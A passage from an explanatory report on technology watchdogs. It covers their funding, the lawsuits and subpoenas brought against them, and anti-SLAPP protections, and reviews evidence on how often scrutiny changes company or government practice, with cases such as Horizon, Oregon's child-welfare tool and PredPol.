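InfluenceWatch's *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a profile by a conservative research group, stresses that EPIC has taken grants of undisclosed size from left-leaning foundations. The complaint about disclosure is partly fair, since EPIC's annual report names its main funders but not how much each gave. But a funder's politics do not show that EPIC's evidence is wrong, and others can check the documents it publishes.

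Some donors have a direct interest in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, and its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $45.2 million in contributions, more than twice EFF's income. In 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for fellows who advised members of Congress on AI. Critics said this steered lawmakers towards speculative dangers and towards rules that could favour leading companies such as Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that a separate organisation chose the fellows. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The funding of campaigners for AI regulation therefore deserves scrutiny, as does that of their opponents.

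### Lawsuits, subpoenas and visa bans

Defending a lawsuit can cost a watchdog a great deal of money even if it doesn't lose the case. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023, after the group reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of the platform's terms and had used another organisation's login to get data. It demanded tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

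In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had a genuine interest in controlling access to its data, but the losses it claimed came from what CCDH published, not from the scraping. X appealed.

Other researchers had reacted long before the ruling. In November 2023, Reuters reported that researchers in one survey had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Most respondents feared that X would sue them. The survey can't show how many studies the lawsuit stopped, because X had also begun charging high prices for data.

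X also sued Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the media, in November 2023. Media Matters had published pictures of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manufactured these pairings by following only extremists and large brands, then refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared. That is a reasonable objection to using the pictures to show how often users saw such pairings, but the pictures did show that X's system allowed them. A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. By July 2025, Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees from this and related disputes, *The New York Times* reported. That is more than three times EPIC's net assets. Media Matters had also laid off staff and considered closing.

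In May 2025, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, including its communications with other watchdogs. The agency said it was investigating whether groups had illegally organised advertising boycotts. In August, a federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's reporting. She cited evidence that Media Matters had dropped some stories about the FTC. An appeals court refused in October to lift her order while the agency appealed.

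Companies can also use discovery against watchdogs. NBC News reported that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it during its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating opposition to its plan to become a more conventional company. That was a fair question for Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. But OpenAI also asked for Encode's private messages about California's SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit.

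Encode denied that Musk funded it and refused to provide the messages. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI never replied. Tyler Johnston, who runs another of the groups, The Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena. A small group that can't get insurance may have to avoid investigations that could lead to a lawsuit.

On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. They included CCDH head Imran Ahmed, the two leaders of the German group HateAid, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index. The department accused them of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing Americans' views. Ahmed, who is British, lived in the United States with his American wife and child, so he risked deportation. Two days later, a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. The others had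 less protection because they lived abroad, and they can no longer easily meet American officials, companies or funders in person.

### Where anti-SLAPP laws help

Most American states have laws to curb strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are weak claims brought to punish or silence a critic. Under a strong anti-SLAPP law such as California's, the defendant can ask for dismissal at the start, which normally pauses discovery. The plaintiff then has to show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success, or the judge dismisses the case and makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees.

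The location of a lawsuit can therefore matter as much as its merits. Federal courts in California apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and Breyer used it to dismiss X's state-law claims against CCDH within eight months. X sued Media Matters in Texas, although neither was based there. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law too, but Media Matters could not use it because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that it does not apply in the federal courts there.

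State anti-SLAPP laws do not cover claims under federal law, so Breyer had to use ordinary grounds to dismiss X's anti-hacking claim. They also do not stop a federal investigation or a visa ban, and they generally do little for a group subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit. Targets of government action have to rely mainly on the First Amendment, as Media Matters did against the FTC. Congress has not passed the federal anti-SLAPP bill that members introduced in December 2024.

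EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt similar protections under a 2024 directive. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element, so it may not apply to purely domestic lawsuits. If someone from outside the EU brings an abusive lawsuit elsewhere against a person in the EU, the directive also lets that person recover the costs in their local courts. This could help a European researcher if an American company sues them in the United States.

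Anti-SLAPP laws can also block valid claims. Because these laws usually pause discovery, a person wrongly accused in a news report may lose before getting the documents that would prove their case. California's law reduces this risk by letting the judge allow specific discovery when the plaintiff has a good reason.

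## How often outside scrutiny leads to change

The strongest evidence on whether outside scrutiny causes change comes from research on the news media in general. None of this research measures changes in technology policy, but it helps show what publicity can achieve without a court or regulator.

### What publicity does by itself

Companies seem to behave worse when fewer reporters are watching. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, examined 26,450 violations of American federal rules between 2000 and 2017 at facilities owned by 1,383 listed companies. The violations ranged from pollution and unsafe workplaces to securities fraud. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at facilities in its area rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

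The full paper reports that local economic conditions do not explain the increase. This matters because newspapers often close in struggling towns, where companies may break rules for other reasons. The data also cover only violations that an agency caught and punished. If reporters had been alerting agencies to some of these, agencies would have caught fewer after a newspaper closed, and the data would understate the increase. The study is especially useful because it measures deterrence, whereas a list of successful investigations can't include violations that a company never committed because it expected a reporter to find out.

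It is usually hard to tell whether news coverage makes people discuss a subject or editors cover what people are already discussing. King, Schneer and White (2017) ran an experiment to separate the two, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trials. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets prepared articles on the same subject within a broad area such as immigration or climate policy. The researchers then picked two similar weeks and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in.

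Publication led to about 13,166 more Twitter posts in the policy area over the week, equal to 62.7% of an average day's posts, or about 10% of a week's. The opinions people expressed also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view taken in the articles. The effect had faded by the sixth day. The researchers chose weeks they expected to be quiet, so the same articles might have had less effect during a major news event.

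People can talk more about an issue without changing their minds about policy. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteers saw a copy of the site with either a true or a false news item at the top. After seeing a true report that crime had fallen, 68.5% of readers said it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a false report that it had risen. But the items had almost no effect on attitudes or policy preferences. The crime reports did not noticeably change how many readers wanted to allow facial recognition in public places.

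Anand and colleagues also put the same crime reports in the site's advertising space, under the name of an unknown outlet. Whether readers saw the true or the false version changed their factual answers by 23.7 percentage points there, compared with 33.3 points in the news section. A company under criticism may therefore be able to buy substantial influence over what readers believe.

The volunteers read one short item full of statistics and answered questions immediately afterward. An investigation with named victims, followed by months of campaigning, might well change more minds. Still, the experiments suggest that watchdogs should not count on a story to change policy by changing public opinion. A story may do more by reaching an official who can act on it.

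### Success rates in the surveys

Prize entries give a rough success rate for investigative journalism. James Hamilton, the economist who calculated the cost of the North Carolina probation series, studied stories that newsrooms entered between 1979 and 2010 for prizes from Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American association. He told Columbia Journalism Review that nearly 15% of the entries listed investigations by others as a result of the story. About 6% listed resignations, 4% indictments, and just over 1% new laws. The average investigation probably achieves less, because newsrooms presumably entered some of their best stories and reported the results themselves. But the entries may have missed some laws that passed after the contest deadline.

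Investigations can be worth their cost even if few succeed, provided the successes are large enough. In an interview with the American Press Institute, Hamilton estimated that the probation series produced $287 in net benefits for every dollar it cost in the first year of the reforms. The estimate depends on how many murders the reforms prevented and on the value economists put on a life. Hamilton also found that about 14% of all entries used government records requests, compared with about 40% of those that led to a policy review. Records may have made those stories more persuasive, but reporters who could wait for records may also have had more time for the rest of their reporting.

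Xiao and colleagues provide figures for AI in particular, from their classification of 1,060 incidents in a public database.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

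The 7% figure for law or policy includes companies that changed their own policies. Governments and regulators made changes in only 54 of the incidents, about 5%.

Many of the incidents never attracted an outside investigation or campaign, so these figures are not success rates for watchdogs. Media organisations investigated 77 of the incidents, and advocacy groups helped bring lawsuits over 44. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it also misses changes that companies made quietly. Its most recent incidents date from late 2024, which left little time for them to lead to a lawsuit or a new law.

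The language model that did most of the classification is another source of error, since it disagreed with human coders on 13% of the responses in a test sample. That rate is higher than the share of incidents that led to compensation or a discontinued product, so the true figures for these rare outcomes could be quite different. But the gap between statements and remedies is too large for such errors to explain easily.

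Johnson and colleagues found a much higher success rate. Of the 40 campaigns against algorithms they studied, 24 (60%) had led an organisation to abandon the system. But they chose campaigns from many fields that had left enough public documents to study, which favours famous cases. They also counted a product as abandoned even if only one of its users had dropped it. The 60% rate is therefore a poor guide to a new campaign's chances. Stewart's study of 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions has a similar problem, because weak cases often never reach the public record.

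Birhane and colleagues compared different kinds of auditors and judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. But they looked only at ProPublica and The Markup for journalism, while their academic sample contained 341 papers. Comparing two leading newsrooms with a whole academic literature will favour the newsrooms. Birhane and colleagues also credit journalists with inspiring the Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, although fair-housing groups and academics had helped to build the case against Facebook's advertising system.

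Their advice to auditors is more useful than the ranking. They found that audits naming a particular company or system and making specific demands had more effect. The Gender Shades follow-up is consistent with this. The three companies named in the first test had cut their error rates by the second, and all three did better than two companies that the first test had not named.

### What makes an organisation drop an algorithm

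Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In the discovery phase, the public learns that an algorithm exists or causes harm. Critics gather more evidence in the diagnosis phase and spread it in the dissemination phase. In the dialogue phase, the critics and the algorithm's owner respond to each other, which may happen in court or on social media. In the decision phase, the owner or a public authority decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the algorithm. The last phase, death, covers what happens after the owner abandons the algorithm.

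Organizations often deny a problem when critics first raise it. A user of Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, posted that it had given her harmful advice. An executive accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation after other users objected, and the association dropped the chatbot. Critics whose complaints were handled publicly generally got better results than those who were given a private meeting.

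The study identifies seven factors that affected whether an organisation abandoned an algorithm and how long it took.

| Factor | What helped the critics |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected used the product themselves, so they knew about it |
| Value proposition | The owner had stated openly what the algorithm was for, so critics could dispute its purpose |
| Dependencies | Few other processes relied on the algorithm |
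| Public notice | The owner announced its plans before using the algorithm |
| Access | Outsiders could test the algorithm |
| Visibility | The criticism got prompt media coverage or spread widely online |
| Regulation | Lawmakers were willing to act, and the law made someone liable for the harm |

Johnson and colleagues drew these factors from the same 40 cases and did not measure how much each one mattered, so the list is more useful for planning a campaign than for predicting its result. But it helps explain why chatbots were scrapped faster than welfare algorithms, since the people affected by welfare algorithms often did not know software was involved.

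Most owners that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Court cases could force an unwilling owner to stop using one, but they took years. The lawyers in the Idaho care-budget case worked on it for 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

Abandoning an algorithm seldom helps the people it has already harmed. In most of the cases, the owner left the algorithm's past decisions in place. One exception was in 2020, when British exam boards replaced grades calculated by an algorithm with teachers' assessments after students protested.

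### Oregon's child-welfare tool

Oregon dropped an algorithm unusually quickly. Since 2018, its Department of Human Services had used software that scored reports of child abuse and neglect to help hotline staff decide which families to investigate. In late April 2022, the Associated Press published a story about the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that had inspired Oregon's. The story cited research showing that the Pennsylvania tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation.

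US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked the department about racial bias. Two weeks after the story appeared, the department decided to stop using its tool, according to Johnson and colleagues, and no court or regulator had to order it to.

The department told staff it had made the decision after "extensive analysis", and said the algorithm would not work with a new screening process it was introducing. It could hardly have developed that process in two weeks, so it had probably been considering a change already. The story and the senator's questions may have sped up the decision rather than caused it.

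Although the story was about Allegheny County, the county kept its tool. It had developed the software with outside researchers, published details of how it worked and defended it for years. Oregon had a replacement ready and had staked less of its reputation on its original tool, so it could easily stop using it. Oregon did not reopen the investigations it had closed.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

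The British Post Office had much more to lose by admitting that its software was faulty. From 1999, it installed Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded repayment from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

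The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. One of them, Alan Bates, helped found a campaign group that year. The Post Office insisted that its Horizon accounting system was reliable and continued to prosecute people.

Campaigners had information and publicity by 2009, but no institution with power over the Post Office was willing or able to establish what had gone wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless a defendant produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's errors that could have provided this evidence. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, and in those cases it did not have to convince an independent prosecutor that its evidence was good enough. The government owned the Post Office, but ministers treated the dispute as a matter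 for the company's managers.

Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. Second Sight reported problems with Horizon the next year, but it relied on the Post Office for documents, and the Post Office ended its work in 2015. A barrister also warned the Post Office in 2013 that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office did not pass this advice on to the people it had prosecuted, and the advice became public only in 2020.

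A lawsuit finally produced the missing evidence. Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office with money from a commercial litigation funder, and used the British equivalent of discovery to get Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". A few days earlier, the Post Office had agreed to settle the case for £57.75 million, but most of the money went to legal and funding costs.

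The ruling did not overturn the convictions, so each person had to appeal separately. Many had lost faith in the courts or wanted to forget the case. By the start of 2024, courts had quashed only about 100 convictions. In the first week of January, the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the campaign. Nine days after the first episode, the government announced that it would quash the remaining convictions by law. Parliament passed the law in May for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own.

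The timing makes it very likely that the drama hastened the law. But it could have this effect partly because a court had already settled the facts, which would still have been in dispute if ITV had shown it in 2009. The drama also relied on the work of reporters and campaigners, who had kept the subpostmasters' accounts in public view for more than a decade.

The Horizon case also shows that a survey done too early can be misleading. A researcher classifying the *Computer Weekly* investigation in 2018 would have recorded no compensation, no change in the law and no admission of fault.

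### When scrutiny misfires

Watchdogs can also get the facts wrong. In October 2022, The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that Meta had let Amit Malviya, an official of India's ruling party, have Instagram posts removed without review. The story seemed plausible because it linked this power to a real Meta programme of exemptions for prominent users, which Frances Haugen's documents had revealed a year earlier. But that programme did not let those users remove other people's posts.

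Meta said the document behind the story was fabricated. The Wire then published what it said was an email from a Meta spokesman, and said two outside experts had authenticated it. Both experts denied this. The Wire retracted its stories later that month and said a team member who had handled much of the technical checking had deceived it. Malviya complained to the police, who searched editors' homes and seized their devices.

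The Wire should have had someone outside the investigation contact the experts and test the evidence. Reuters had much stronger evidence for its 2025 reporting on Meta's chatbot rules, because Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A retraction also does damage beyond the newsroom that made the mistake, since companies can cite it to cast doubt on accurate leaks.

Accurate criticism may not end a practice if the product returns under another name. PredPol sold software that used past crime reports to predict where crimes would happen, and critics argued that it sent police back to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily. Several cities dropped it. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020, though their chief blamed the cost of the pandemic rather than the criticism.

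PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Johnson and colleagues report that public records showed it still had contracts with dozens of cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported. That year, SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology and kept maintaining versions of it.

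When a campaign persuades one city to cancel a contract, the vendor can still sell to others. Campaigners who want to stop the technology's use elsewhere need to keep tracking it after the company changes its name or sells its assets. A law will also stay effective longer if it describes what the software does instead of naming the product.

### How to test a claim of impact

Watchdogs have an incentive to claim credit for changes because donors want results. Hamilton told the American Press Institute that Richard Tofel, then at ProPublica, had calculated that its budget of about $10 million a year produced eight to ten significant policy changes annually. That would be impressive value, but the estimate came from ProPublica, and it is hard to know how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

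Timing is the easiest thing to check. A change that began before an investigation was published can't have resulted from its publication, although the organisation may have been responding to reporters' questions. A short gap between publication and change is better evidence of influence than a long one. Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition followed George Floyd's murder far more closely than it followed the ACLU's test of the software. But a long gap does not rule out influence if lawyers or legislators were using the evidence in the meantime, as they were with Horizon.

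The best evidence that outside scrutiny led to a change is an internal email or a witness's testimony explaining why officials made it. A bill that copies an advocacy group's wording is also strong evidence, as is a company's fix for the exact fault that a test exposed. Public statements are less reliable, because a company may credit its own research to avoid admitting that critics were right, and a politician may praise a campaign that had little to do with the decision.

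Rival causes are harder to rule out, because the person making the claim may not know about them. In Oregon, the main alternative explanation was the new screening process, and in Los Angeles it was the budget. An investigator can look for rival causes in budgets, meeting minutes and plans from before the story appeared. They can also check whether a similar organisation that did not face the same criticism made the same change at the same time. If it did, the criticism probably was not decisive.

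Several groups can honestly claim the same success. ProPublica, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the ACLU and a trade union could each make a good case for listing Facebook's 2019 settlement among their achievements, so adding up the claims in their annual reports would count it four times. It is more sensible to ask what each group contributed that the others could not easily have replaced, such as ProPublica's first test or the clients who were able to sue.

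A group can make claims about its impact easier to test by writing down what it hopes to change before it publishes, so that it can't take credit for whatever happens to follow. It should also check again a year or two later, when it will be clearer whether the organisation it investigated has kept any promise to change.
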